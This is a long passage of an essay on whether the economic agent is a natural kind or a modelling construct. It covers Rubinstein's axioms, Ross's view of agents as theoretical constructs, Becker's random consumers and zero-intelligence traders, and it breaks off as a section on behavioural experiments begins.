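# Is the economic agent a natural kind or a modelling construct, and what follows for modelling AI systems?

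## What is an economic agent?

An economic agent is the decision-making unit in an economic model: the buyer, seller, saver or bidder whose choices an economist wants to explain. Economists describe an agent by its preferences and options, work out what it will choose, and then study what happens when many agents trade or compete. An agent's preferences are usually far more consistent than a real person's, so philosophers and economists disagree about what sort of thing the agent is. Some think it is a drastically simplified human being, while others think it is a device that economists built to explain markets and strategic contests, and that people resemble it some of the time and firms or countries may resemble it better. This disagreement matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers now ascribe preferences, beliefs and intentions to AI systems, and what they can mean by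 this depends partly on what economists meant by it first.

### The formal definition

*Lecture Notes in Microeconomic Theory: The Economic Agent*, a graduate textbook by Ariel Rubinstein (2012), begins with the question of what a modeller should specify about an agent. A modeller could include the agent's name, age, personal history, brain structure and emotional state, but economists specify only the agent's attitude to the options in some set.

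Suppose the set contains an apple, a pear and a fig. A preference relation is a ranking of these options, which economists write as x ≽ y and read as "x is at least as good as y". The standard theory puts two conditions on it:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who ranks the apple above the pear and the pear above the fig must rank the apple above the fig.

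These conditions exclude more than they seem to. Rubinstein pictures the agent filling in a long questionnaire with one question for each pair of options, and lists the answers that completeness rules out. The agent cannot answer that the two options are incomparable, or that its preference depends on the circumstances. It also cannot answer that it loves one and hates the other, because the ranking does not record strength of feeling.

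A utility function assigns a number to each option so that U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For the fruit, it could assign 3 to the apple, 2 to the pear and 1 to the fig, or equally well 300, 2 and −40. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function. Assigning 3 to the apple therefore does not mean that the agent gets three units of something from it.

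When the set of options is finite, a complete and transitive ranking always has a utility function: we can assign 1 to the worst options, 2 to the worst of the rest, and so on. When the set is infinite, such a ranking may have no utility function. For example, someone might rank baskets of bread and wine by the amount of bread, using the amount of wine only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function fits it if bread and wine can vary continuously. The function would have to give each quantity of bread its own interval of the number line, to hold the baskets with that much bread and different amounts of wine. These intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more quantities of bread than fractions. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming continuity, which means that if x is better than y, then anything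 close enough to x is also better than anything close enough to y.

The weak axiom of revealed preference connects the ranking to behaviour. If an agent satisfies the axiom and takes x from a set that also contains y, it never takes y from a set that also contains x, unless it ranks the two equally. For example, a buyer breaks the axiom by taking the apple from a bowl with all three fruits, then switching to the pear after someone else has eaten the fig.

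Or suppose that the buyer takes the apple over the pear, the pear over the fig, and the fig over the apple. (In Rubinstein's version, a monkey looking for a tree to sleep in jumps around three trees forever.) If all three fruits are on offer, every choice conflicts with an earlier one. Taking the apple, for example, conflicts with having taken the fig over it.

Rubinstein turns this observation into a proof. Assume that we know what the agent would choose from every pair and every trio of options, and that the choices obey the weak axiom. Read a ranking off the pairs: x ≽ y if the agent would take x when offered the two. The ranking is complete because the agent always takes something. It is transitive because a cycle would leave no permissible choice from the trio, as with the fruit. A further step shows that the agent's choice from any larger set is whatever stands highest in this ranking.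 To choose consistently and to choose as if maximising a utility function therefore come, for a finite set of options, to the same thing. (An economist who sees only what people buy at market prices, and never gets to offer them arbitrary pairs, needs a stronger axiom that covers whole chains of choices.)

### What can satisfy it

The philosopher and economist Don Ross, in his 2012 handbook chapter *The Economic Agent: Not Human, But Important*, defines the agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function". That is, an agent is whatever a modeller attaches a utility function to. It does not have to be an organism or have a brain, feelings or plans.

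Ross deliberately took from Rubinstein's book only the parts that can be stated without assumptions about how an agent represents or computes anything, because otherwise the definition would already have settled whether agents need a psychology. He says the selection is his own. Rubinstein reads preferences as a summary of someone's mental attitudes, and remarks that people have preferences even when they face no choice, such as tastes in paintings they will never be able to buy. He also insists that a model in economics consists of both mathematics and an interpretation. So it is fair to say that the mathematics makes no reference to a mind, but less fair to say that economists in general mean nothing mental by it. Whether preferences are inner states or summaries of choice is a separate dispute.

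Still, the mathematical definition covers systems that never compare their options. A simple program for buying plane tickets might go through the available flights in a fixed order, score each one, and buy the first that scores at least 70, or the last flight on the list if none does. The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon called this kind of rule satisficing and offered it as an alternative to maximising. Yet Rubinstein shows that such choices fit a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking places all the flights that score 70 or more at the top, in the order of the list, and all the others below them, in reverse order. The program always buys the available flight that ranks highest, so it has a utility function in the full textbook sense, even though its code contains no ranking.

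A small change to the rule can break this result. In Rubinstein's variation, an employer hires the first applicant with good enough grades, listing applicants alphabetically when there are only a few and by social security number when there are many. Someone who wins on the long list may lose on a short list drawn from it. If so, no ranking of applicants fits the employer's choices. An observer who saw only a handful of hiring decisions might easily miss this.

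A firm counts as an economic agent on the same terms as a person, and can fail to qualify in the same way. Suppose three directors must choose among three projects. The first ranks them a, b, c; the second b, c, a; the third c, a, b. Each director's ranking is consistent, but if they vote on two projects at a time, the majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Because these preferences form a cycle, the board has no preference relation. Rubinstein uses the same pattern to describe one person who weighs three considerations and follows the majority of them, so the problem can also arise for an individual. He also warns against being too pleased with the theory's generality, because assumptions that seem reasonable for one person may be unreasonable for several people with different aims.

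People do not easily meet the definition of an agent either. Rubinstein gave students a questionnaire about nine holiday packages, which differed in city, price, food and lodging, and asked them to compare every pair. Of the 458 who answered, only 57 (12%) never violated transitivity. The median student had seven inconsistent trios. The wording caused some of this. Two of the packages were the same, with the features listed in a different order, and although every student called them equal, a quarter became inconsistent when they compared each of the two with a certain third package. Still, it is striking how few people strictly met the definition with only nine options.

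In practice, economists apply the definition wherever it is useful. Foley (2002), in *The Strange History of the Economic Agent*, says they are not attached to any particular version of the agent, which may be a person, a household, a firm or a nation, and that some models split one person into several agents with conflicting preferences. Ross also counts starfish, which have no brains, as agents.

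### From pleasure-seeker to utility function

Economists took about seventy years to arrive at such a minimal notion, and they started from something with a body. Before that, the main actors in the political economy of Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx were the classes of workers, capitalists and landowners. In Foley's account, an individual mattered only as an example of a class, and theorists left out aberrations such as a thrifty worker or a spendthrift capitalist.

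In the 1870s the individual consumer became the central agent in economic theory. William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, wrote that "to maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics". He and Léon Walras, another early theorist, imagined a consumer with a limited budget who gets pleasure from goods, and gets less from each further helping of the same good. They treated pleasure as a quantity that only the consumer could judge, by introspection. One basket of goods might yield 20 units of pleasure and another 25 (the example is from Hands, 2007, *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*).

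Even this consumer was less than a whole person. Ross points out that Jevons confined economics to what he considered the "lower" wants, which were largely material and private, and that neither Jevons nor Walras thought people should put such wants first. On Ross's reading, the agent was human because its pleasures took place inside one body. Ross writes the assumption that each agent corresponds to exactly one human organism as A⇔O. It was so natural in the 1870s that nobody needed to state it.

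The theory's weak point was its reliance on pleasure. Hands observes that introspection counted as a respectable form of observation for most of the nineteenth century, but no longer did by the early twentieth. Although the theory had not changed, its evidence was no longer accepted, and critics of economics used this against it.

Vilfredo Pareto used indifference curves to get around the problem. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods between which a consumer is indifferent (four apples and one pear, say, or two apples and two pears). Francis Edgeworth had invented these curves and derived them from utility, which he treated as a known quantity. Pareto instead took the curves as given by experience and worked out the rest of the theory from them. He remarked that the individual might as well disappear, provided that he left behind a photograph of his tastes. According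 to *The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007), neoclassical economics had rested on theoretical and experimental psychology before this reformulation.

John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took up Pareto's idea in 1934 and rebuilt the theory of demand on it. Part of their argument was that the theory predicts the same purchases whether a consumer's indifference curves are numbered 1, 2, 3 or 10, 50, 51. The size of the numbers, which Jevons had thought of as the size of a pleasure, therefore didn't matter. Historians call this the ordinalist revolution because it kept only the order of the options.

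In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that even the newest work still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start with purchases at different prices and incomes, require that they be consistent, and derive the laws of demand from that. In Ross's drastic account, which draws mainly on Samuelson's *Foundations* of 1947, the theory starts with the demand that economists observe in the aggregate. If that demand has certain testable properties, some set of preferences fits it. Something must keep those preferences stable, which might be individual psychology or something else, but Samuelson declared that this was not his concern. Ross concludes that the agent has no role in such a theory.

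Scholars disagree about why Samuelson wanted this. The standard story, which Hands describes in order to challenge it, presents revealed preference as a thoroughly behaviourist programme, the last stage of a long escape from psychology. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects the label and finds that Samuelson tried conflicting approaches before his views on utility settled around mid-1938. Ross allows behaviourism some influence but gives more weight to pressure, built up over decades within economics, to make it a social science independent of individual psychology. Samuelson's motive matters less for the nature of the agent than the outcome, which was that by the late 1940s nothing in the mathematics required the agent to be human.

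Economists soon began using the word "agent" again, with the rise of game theory and of general equilibrium theory, the study of whole economies in which every market clears at once. Ross thinks they were right to do so, but he denies that this tied agents to bodies again.

### What Ross contrasts with what

Ross writes that people are "pre-theoretical entities found in the world", while economic agency is a theoretical construction that economists developed along with a family of models. On his account, a psychologist who studies human choice begins with a natural organism and is still describing that organism even after ignoring nearly all of its properties. An economist begins with a market or a strategic contest, then specifies competing units that will make the model work. These units are artifacts for modelling social phenomena.

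Ross compares the term "agent" to "income", using an example from Bernt Stigum. Anyone can look up last year's salary, but no payslip shows last year's income as economists define it, which is the most a person could have spent during the year and still been as wealthy at the end as at the beginning. "Income" sounds like an everyday word, but it belongs to a theory, and nobody thinks economists should stop using it for that reason. Ross thinks "agent" is also a theoretical term, since we meet people and never economic agents.

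The word "artifact" can be confusing here because it can describe either a concept or the things the concept applies to. Ross says economists built the concept of an economic agent. The ticket-buying program and the firm are artifacts in a more ordinary sense, since engineers wrote the program and founders set up the firm. That has no bearing on whether economists constructed the concept. A constructed concept can apply to a human being, whom no engineer designed, as well as to a program.

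A natural kind, the usual alternative to a mere construction, is a class whose members share properties for some underlying reason, so that what we learn about some of them extends to the others. Copper is the standard example. A chemist who measures the melting point and conductivity of a few pure samples can rely on the results for copper anywhere, because all of it has the same atomic structure. The class of objects in my visual field also has definite members (at the moment a lamp, a cup and part of a neighbour's roof), but nobody could learn about the roof by studying the cup. Anyone who studies some economic agents to draw conclusions about others, whether from consumers to firms or from people to programs, is assuming that economic agents share properties for some underlying reason, as samples of copper do.

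Three questions about the economic agent have separate answers: whether theorists devised the concept, whether it picks out something real, and whether people are its standard instances. Calling agents "constructed" therefore doesn't settle whether they belong with the lamp and the cup.

The history from Jevons to Samuelson leaves little doubt that theorists devised the concept of the economic agent. But physicists devised the concept of a boson, and few people think bosons are therefore unreal. A concept that begins as theory can turn out to describe something that already existed, or it can turn out to describe nothing real.

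Rubinstein and Ross both hold that theorists constructed the concept of the economic agent, but they disagree about what economic models are for and whether the typical agent is a person. Rubinstein likens models to fables and does not regard them as attempts to describe the world. He calls everything in economic theory the creation of people like his students. Yet the agent he usually has in mind is a person, "with one head, one heart, two eyes, and two ears". Ross expects economics to describe and explain actual markets, and he denies that a person is the normal case. What it would take for a constructed concept to pick out a natural kind depends on what one thinks natural kinds are.

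Ross disagrees with behavioural economists, who bring the findings of psychology into economics, about whether people are the standard economic agents. He grants that no economist of note believes agents *must* be human organisms, and that behavioural economists readily model firms, households and parts of persons. But they take the whole adult human being as the concept's starting point and treat these other cases as extensions. Ross thinks the starting point is the market, and that economists are "venturing away from base camp" whenever they turn to individuals.

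Whether the theory of the economic agent is about people or markets affects what counts as evidence for or against it. If it is about people, the 401 students whose holiday preferences were circular are counterexamples. If it is about markets, those students are merely poor examples of an agent, like the divided board of directors, and economists should test the theory against prices.

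## Why call the economic agent a construction?

Ross argues that economic agents obviously differ from people because agents are theoretical constructions and people aren't. He accepts the complaint, made for more than a century, that agents are nothing like people because they are too consistent, too good at calculation and too indifferent to their neighbours. But he rejects the conclusion many critics draw, that economists should study real people instead. He compares agents to fields in physics, which have little in common with rocks and tables, and says he has never heard anyone tell physicists to give up fields and go back to generalising about rocks.

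He calls the assumption behind such advice "normative phenomenalism", the view that a science should describe things as we ordinarily meet them, without theoretical entities. Nobody seems to hold this view about science in general. Even philosophers who doubt that we are entitled to believe in unobservable things, such as Bas van Fraassen, don't ask physicists to stop modelling them. Ross argues that economics is not a special case, even though consumers, firms and prices may seem observable in a way that bosons are not, because these everyday words are theoretical terms in economics, just as "income" is.

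The comparison with physics proves only that economists need not apologise for abstraction, not that the agent is a good abstraction. Ross accepts that economists must justify it.

His justification starts from what economists want to explain, which he takes to be investment, competition and strategic interaction. Explaining competition requires a concept of a competing unit, and the agent is whichever such concept is most useful. The agents might be telephone companies in an auction of radio frequencies, or governments in a tariff war.

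The agents need only the properties that this job requires. In a perfectly competitive market, two sellers have the same options and the same kind of aim. They differ only in that each wants profits for itself, so an economist can ignore everything else about them. When one seller's choices constrain another's in ways that market prices don't fully capture, the economist models the situation as a game. The players may then differ in their aims and options, but the economist still doesn't need to know their personal histories.

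### Three readings of postwar economics

Samuelson had built a theory of demand in which the agent had no role, yet economists soon went back to talking about agents. Ross distinguishes three ways to understand this:

- Economists really did eliminate the agent after the Second World War, and only the word came back.
- They kept the agent but gave up A⇔O, the assumption of one agent per organism, whether or not they noticed.
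- Samuelson's theory was a brief wobble, after which economists returned to the human agent of Jevons and Walras.

He offers these as reconstructions made with hindsight, not as claims about what economists in 1950 had in mind. Behavioural economists who call for a revolution believe that the human agent returned, as do followers of Amartya Sen, who in 1977 called the standard agents "rational fools". If economics has been about human beings all along and describes them badly, it needs new foundations. Ross thinks that economists kept the agent without A⇔O. On that view, the agent's poor likeness to human beings is not a fault, because economists were not using it to describe them.

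Ross has two reasons for denying that economists eliminated the agent. The first is game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced to economics in 1944. An economist can't use total demand to work out whether an airline will match a rival's fare cut, and instead has to specify what each airline wants and can do. Ross says that once we are talking about entities with different utility functions and strategies, it would be obtuse to deny that we are talking about agents.

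The other reason is general equilibrium theory. To complete it in 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu had to define exactly what an economy and its participants are. They assumed that each participant can rank all possible states of the world and that this ranking never changes. Ross considers this an excellent reason not to identify the participants with people. If a utility function defines an agent, a man who stops liking coffee at forty becomes a different agent, because his utility function has changed.

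Game theory pulled economists back towards psychology for a while. Many games have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. To predict which equilibrium would occur, most economic game theorists in the 1980s began to treat solutions as descriptions of what the players believe about one another, and they added ever stricter conditions on what a rational player may believe. The resulting players had a kind of psychology, but it was unlike that of humans because they revised all their beliefs instantly by the laws of probability.

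According to Ross, this programme had largely ended by 2000, because different conditions appealed to conflicting intuitions about what is rational. Much of the work that replaced it relies less on psychology. Auction theorists study consortia that hire game theorists and buy software, so the bidder really does make calculations that no person in it could make. In evolutionary game theory, successful strategies spread by inheritance or imitation, and the individuals who carry them don't need to think at all.

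### Countries with preferences

Ross relies most on what economists do when they are not discussing foundations. They usually model firms and households as agents, and in international economics they often model countries. Most of them never estimate an individual person's utility function. They measure things like how total demand responds to changes in prices or interest rates. Textbooks on international trade even use indifference curves for entire nations, with a warning that these don't break down into the curves of individual citizens.

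His most detailed example is the gravity model of trade, which goes back to Jan Tinbergen in 1962. In a simplified form, it is

M = α × Y₁^β × Y₂^γ × D^σ

where M is the value of the goods that flow from one country to another, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two countries' incomes, D is the distance between them, and the other letters are constants to estimate from data. (The fuller version also includes the two populations and a random error.) If β and γ are 1 and σ is −1, a country exports twice as much to a partner that is twice as rich, and half as much to one that is twice as far away.

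Economists used this equation for years because it fitted the data. They did not accept it as a proper part of trade theory because it lacked microfoundations, meaning that nobody had derived it from the choices of optimising agents. James Anderson attempted a derivation in 1979, but critics called it ad hoc. In 2001 Robert Feenstra and colleagues proposed and tested one that many found sufficient. As Ross describes it, countries find it efficient to produce more varieties of goods than they need at home, and then they sell the surplus in each other's markets. The optimising agents in this account are countries, and economists who found it persuasive didn't ask for a further derivation from the choices of firms or citizens.

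The example may be a little less clear-cut than Ross makes it. The derivation relies on monopolistic competition, which is ordinarily a theory of firms that each sell their own variety of a product. A critic could therefore say that firms were part of the derivation from the start, though firms aren't people either.

In macroeconomics, some of the best-known models of the 1980s treat an entire economy as one "representative" agent that lives forever, and explain booms and slumps by when it invests and takes its profits. The justification is that participants in a competitive market differ only in whose profits they pursue, so one of them can represent all. Ross doesn't mind that this agent is peculiar, provided that the model passes statistical tests. He also thinks people misjudge such models when they read psychology into them. When Robert Lucas and others claimed that all unemployment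 is voluntary, commentators took it as a callous remark about the unemployed. According to Ross, the claim was that a competitive market does not settle into an equilibrium that wastes people's labour, and it had no bearing on how any worker felt.

The excuse fails when the participants differ in more than whose profits they pursue, as an example with two people shows. Suppose Ann and Bob share a household and each have 12 to spend every week. Ann always buys six pears first and spends the rest on apples. Bob always buys six apples first and spends the rest on pears.

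| | Ann | Bob | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (apple 1, pear 2) | 0 apples, 6 pears | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 9 pears |
| Week 2 (apple 2, pear 1) | 3 apples, 6 pears | 6 apples, 0 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

Ann and Bob are each consistent, but in both weeks the household could have bought the other week's basket for 21 and kept 3 in change. Assuming that more fruit is better, it can't have been indifferent between the baskets, since it could have bought the rejected one and spent the change on more fruit. Its choices therefore break the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no such utility function fits the household, although one fits each of its members. The household also buys more apples when apples get more expensive.

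Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved in the early 1970s that even if every consumer in an economy has a well-behaved utility function, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way, apart from a few restrictions (for example, the value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell). There may therefore be several sets of prices at which every market clears. Ross says that these results shook economists' confidence that they could study the aggregate and ignore the individuals. An economist who models a country as a single representative agent also has to assume that its total demand behaves like one agent's, which the consistency of its citizens does not guarantee.

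### Demand without preferences

Ross also appeals to a 1962 result by the economist Gary Becker. Economists usually derive the law of demand (people buy less of a good when its price rises) by assuming that consumers maximise utility. Becker derived it by assuming that consumers choose at random.

Suppose a consumer has an income of 100 and can buy two goods, each with a price of 1. The consumer spends all the income but picks the combination at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely. One week the consumer might buy 90 units of the first good and 10 of the second, and the next week 20 and 80. Over many weeks the consumer averages 50 of each.

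Now the price of the first good doubles to 2. We raise the consumer's income to 150 so that they can still afford the old average basket (50 × 2 + 50 × 1). The new budget line runs from 75 units of the first good to 150 units of the second, and random points on it average 37.5 units of the first and 75 of the second. Demand for the first good has fallen by a quarter, although the consumer has no preferences. Without the rise in income, it would have fallen by half, to 25.

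Becker also considered inert consumers, who stick to their old basket if they can. In the same example, someone used to buying 80 units of the first good and 20 of the second would need 180 to keep doing so, and has to cut back. Someone used to 30 and 70 needs only 130 and can carry on as before. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) explain in *The economic consequences of homo economicus* that demand for the more expensive good again falls on average, because the price rise forces some consumers to change their baskets while the others can keep theirs.

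The random points need not be equally likely. Suppose that the consumer spends a random share of income on the first good, and that the share averages *a*. The average quantity is then *a* × income ÷ price, which falls as the price rises, whatever the distribution of the shares. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) gives this proof, which assumes that the average share stays the same when the price changes. If our consumer's share rose from 50% to 80% when the first good became more expensive, the average purchase would be 60 units, more than before. The law of demand therefore depends both on the budget and on consumers not being generally drawn to expensive things.

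Peck points out that the average purchases are exactly what a maximiser with a standard kind of utility function would choose. In our example, multiplying the two quantities gives a suitable function. The new average basket scores 37.5 × 75 = 2,812.5, and no other affordable basket scores higher. The average therefore satisfies the textbook definition of an agent, although the consumer behind it chooses at random. Ann and Bob are the opposite case, since each of them satisfies the definition but the two combined do not.

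Ross concludes that most applied work on consumers makes no real use of the idea that economic agents are people. That seems right, but Becker's result may support a stronger conclusion than Ross wants. If demand falls as prices rise even when nobody acts on preferences, economists might as well drop the agent altogether, and Ross denies that they have done so. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), a blog post that calls Becker's paper brilliant, mocks keeping an assumption because it is superfluous, and compares this to assuming that utility is purple. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, a history of how economists have used the random consumer, likewise calls it a "weak" defence to say that people behave as if they were rational.

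Economists still need the agent to explain strategic interaction, where assuming random choice no longer gives the right answer. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, imagines a mugger who stops a pedestrian with five dollars. The mugger would rather not shoot, but will if the pedestrian refuses to open his wallet. A pedestrian who thinks ahead hands over the money. One who chooses at random is just as likely to keep walking as he would be without the mugger, because the threat doesn't remove any of his options. A price rise affects Becker's consumer by making some baskets unaffordable, whereas a threat affects only someone who takes it into account. Ross's position is consistent, since game theory was one of his reasons for keeping the agent, but Becker supports only the part about buyers who take prices as given.

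Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker doesn't explain how prices reach the level at which supply meets demand. Consumers who choose at random may respond to prices, but Kirzner thought that reaching this level required people who learn from their disappointments and revise their plans.

### Markets full of random traders

Thirty years later, an experiment showed how much of this can result from the rules of a market. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that name prices at random. The market was a continuous double auction, the format of many stock exchanges, in which buyers and sellers can name a price at any time and a deal takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller had a private cost. People traded first to provide a baseline,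 followed by two kinds of program. One ignored its value or cost, while the other never quoted a price at which it would lose money.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders actually obtain. Suppose two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The best result is for the first buyer to buy from the first seller, for a gain of 8, and for the other two not to trade. If the second buyer buys from the first seller instead, that trade gains 4 and the remaining pair can gain only 2, so the total is 6 and the efficiency is 75%.

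The unconstrained programs' prices were little more than noise. With the constraint, efficiency rose to nearly 100 percent, and *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) describes the scores as virtually indistinguishable from those of the human markets. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

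The four traders above suggest how this can happen. The buyer who values the item at 10 bids at random between 0 and 10, while the other buyer bids at random between 0 and 6, so the first buyer makes the higher bid 70% of the time. The range of possible deals also shrinks as trading goes on. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) gives this narrowing as Gode and Sunder's own explanation.

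But Gode and Sunder also measured profit dispersion, which compares what each trader earned with what that trader would have earned at the equilibrium price, and here the random programs did worse than people. According to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), Gode and Sunder therefore recommended profit dispersion over efficiency as a sign of traders' intelligence. So economists need to consider traders' minds when they study who gets the money, though perhaps not when they study how much a market produces.

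The constraint also builds a little economic rationality into the programs, because a program that never pays more than its private value avoids losses. The programmer has supplied that rationality. An auctioneer can turn away a buyer who has no cash, but can't enforce this constraint without knowing what the item is worth to the buyer, which is private. The programs also have no memory, so they can't use one day's prices to do better the next.

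Later researchers have still found such traders useful. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) reports that models with random orders sometimes predict real auctions well, because the structure of the auction appears to matter more than the participants' reasoning. These models have also led to "low intelligence" versions, which base the pattern of orders more closely on data. This partly answers Kirzner, since sensible prices in some markets need much less purposeful behaviour from traders than he thought, though they seem to need some.

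### Why economists end up with people

When a model that treats a firm, household or country as a single agent fails, economists usually divide it into the people or groups inside it. If a company behaves inconsistently, they distinguish the chief executive from the shareholders. If a household does, they distinguish the husband from the wife. If a country's trade policy makes no sense, they look for the lobbies and politicians who fought over it. This habit suggests that people are the real agents and that firms and countries are convenient shorthand. Ross considers it the best argument for A⇔O.

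He replies that economists' habit of taking failed models apart doesn't show that they regard people as basic. To show that, they would have to prefer a model made of people even when a model made of something else works. He cites the gravity model as evidence that they don't. He also objects to philosophers supplying ultimate units for a science that leaves them unspecified. And economists don't always stop at people. Behavioural economists sometimes explain a person's inconsistency as a contest between shorter-term and longer-term interests.

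I'd model the household in the fruit example as two agents, because two simple rules explain purchases that otherwise look perverse. Ross can accept that reason for splitting it.

 

His account of why economists want microfoundations is less convincing. He speculates that microeconomics has more powerful and elegant mathematics than macroeconomics, and that people with a good toolkit use it wherever they can. Macroeconomists usually give a different reason, which is that large-scale regularities tend to break down once governments try to exploit them, so economists look for something underneath that doesn't change with policy. People's tastes are an obvious candidate, which gives economists a practical reason to move towards modelling actual people. But the tastes in their models often belong to the immortal representative agent, so most economists have moved only part of the way.

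Welfare is harder for Ross to account for. Economists praise markets for efficiency, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. If the agents in the theory aren't people, it is unclear why anyone should care whether they get what they prefer.

Ross agrees that only people's welfare counts, and accuses economists who would count anything else of imposing their own values on society. He says individualism is the right standard for judging economies but a false description of what they consist of. He connects the two claims by arguing that human organisms become distinct persons only through long effort, with a good deal of help and pressure from others, and that we value individuals partly because they don't "just drop out of the womb".

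To judge a policy, Ross asks whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. If a trade agreement brings exporters 100 and costs farmers 60, the exporters could pay the farmers 60 and keep 40. But the exporters may never pay. Ross expects people to bargain over the result and then adjust their ideas of fairness to fit the bargain. He admits that this won't satisfy a philosopher who wants to respect the farmers' original sense of justice, but he points out that the society is materially richer.

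This answer makes welfare a fact about human beings that economists can't simply infer from the preferences of agents. In Becker's example, an economist who took the fitted utility function seriously would report that the consumer's utility had risen from 2,500 to 2,812.5, but the consumer doesn't like anything and so can't be better off by its own standards. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* concludes that Becker's result completely undermines welfare economics. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer similarly argue that, without rational consumers, economists can still claim that markets are orderly but not that they are optimal. (Gode and Sunder could still speak of efficiency because they had assigned a value or a cost to every trader themselves.) Ross can accept this because he measures success by material wealth, but many economists would find it a large concession.

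### The quarrel over Robbins and Samuelson

Ross had defended a similar view in his 2005 book, *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science: Microexplanation*, where he associated it with Samuelson and the British economist Lionel Robbins. The historian of economics Wade Hands objected in *Introspection, Revealed Preference, and Neoclassical Economics* (2008). In *Reply to Hands*, Ross summarizes the objection as a charge that the association was gratuitous and historically misleading.

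Ross answered that Hands had ignored how critical the book was of both men. He also thought the complaint about Robbins depended on the absurd principle that a writer may link two historical views only if they are identical. Hands's *Rejoinder to Ross* (2009) discusses how Ross connected Robbins's theory of individual choice with ordinal utility.

The two ancestors make an awkward pair. Both kept economics apart from the study of the mind, but they disagreed about behaviourist psychology. Ross notes in his 2012 chapter that Robbins dismissed the behaviourism of his day as a "queer cult", while the revealed preference theorists considered their theory's agreement with it a modest virtue.

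Hands's criticism does limited damage to the 2012 argument, because Ross no longer needs Robbins or Samuelson to have agreed with him. He needs postwar economics to make better sense without A⇔O than with it, and the gravity model is better evidence for that than anything Robbins believed. But this defence makes his argument depend on what economists do, which could change. Hands observes elsewhere that ideas from experimental psychology have begun to affect how economists use rational choice theory. If economists came to reject successful models of firms or countries because the psychology was wrong, Ross's argument would fail by his own test.

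The dispute later moved from history to welfare. In 2013 Hands criticised newer versions of revealed preference theory as accounts of normative economics, which judges outcomes as better or worse. He also called Ross's broader philosophy "the elephant in the room". *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021) answers him from Ross's side, but concedes that the answer requires substantially rethinking normative economics.

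## Could people or parts of brains be the real economic agents?

People may be the best candidates for real economic agents, even if economists can manage without modelling them. Nobody has to decide where a human organism ends, whereas a modeller chooses the boundary of a household and can redraw it if the model fails. Human beings also have similar nervous systems and a common evolutionary history, so what psychologists learn from a few hundred of them often holds for millions. We would expect this of a natural kind, but nothing comparable connects a household with a telephone company.

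Referring to the body also helps with a problem in Ross's definition, which makes the man who stopped liking coffee a different agent even though he kept his mortgage, pension and bank account. Anyone who wants to explain why he saved for his old age has to track the same organism before and after the change.

### Whose preferences?

In *Agent Identity in Economics*, the economist John Davis (2001) defines agency as the power to initiate and bring about events, and asks how economists tell one agent from another. He thinks they can't do this with standard theory, because it distinguishes individuals by their preferences, which is circular. To pick out Ann by her preferences, an economist must know that they are hers and not Bob's, and so must already have picked out Ann.

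Davis applies this to Gary Becker's theory of the family, in which the husband's preferences represent everyone's. The theory can't distinguish a husband who imposes his own wishes from a family that shares them. Later economists modelled husband and wife as two bargainers, but Davis replies that these economists simply assumed the two were independent agents.

In practice, an economist identifies Ann by her name or address, which they can trace to her body. So Davis seems right that economists depend on something the theory leaves out. This doesn't prove that the organism is the agent, since a registration number identifies a company just as well. Davis warns against assuming that individuals are always agents, and wants economists to establish when and how individuals can act as agents.

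Amartya Sen objected that the standard economic agent has too simple a mind. *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises the assumption that people pursue their self-interest in each act, and contrasts two ways in which they depart from it. Sympathy means that other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. Commitment means acting on a principle even when another choice would leave one better off. In Sen's example, a person who tries to stop torture acts from sympathy if the thought of it makes them feel sick, and from commitment if they feel no worse but think it is wrong.

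An economist can handle sympathy by including other people's welfare in the utility function. Commitment is harder to handle because it separates what people choose from what is good for them. The economist could define people's interests as whatever they choose, which Sen calls definitional egoism, but then no behaviour could count against the claim that people are self-interested. Sen concludes that one preference ranking per person is not enough, and proposes metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, a meat-eater may prefer steak to lentils but wish to have the opposite preference, a wish that no single ranking of dishes can represent.

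Principles can also make a sensible person look inconsistent. In an example from Sen's later work, a polite guest refuses the last apple in a bowl but would take it if there were another. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the guest chooses the apple over nothing when there are two apples, but nothing over the same apple when it is the last. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* argues that because rational choice underlies all economic models, critics often mistakenly take the failure of a model to mean that people are irrational.

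### What the experiments found

Behavioural economists have the most evidence that people differ from textbook agents. Ross sorts their findings into four groups, which concern uncertainty, framing, time and other people.

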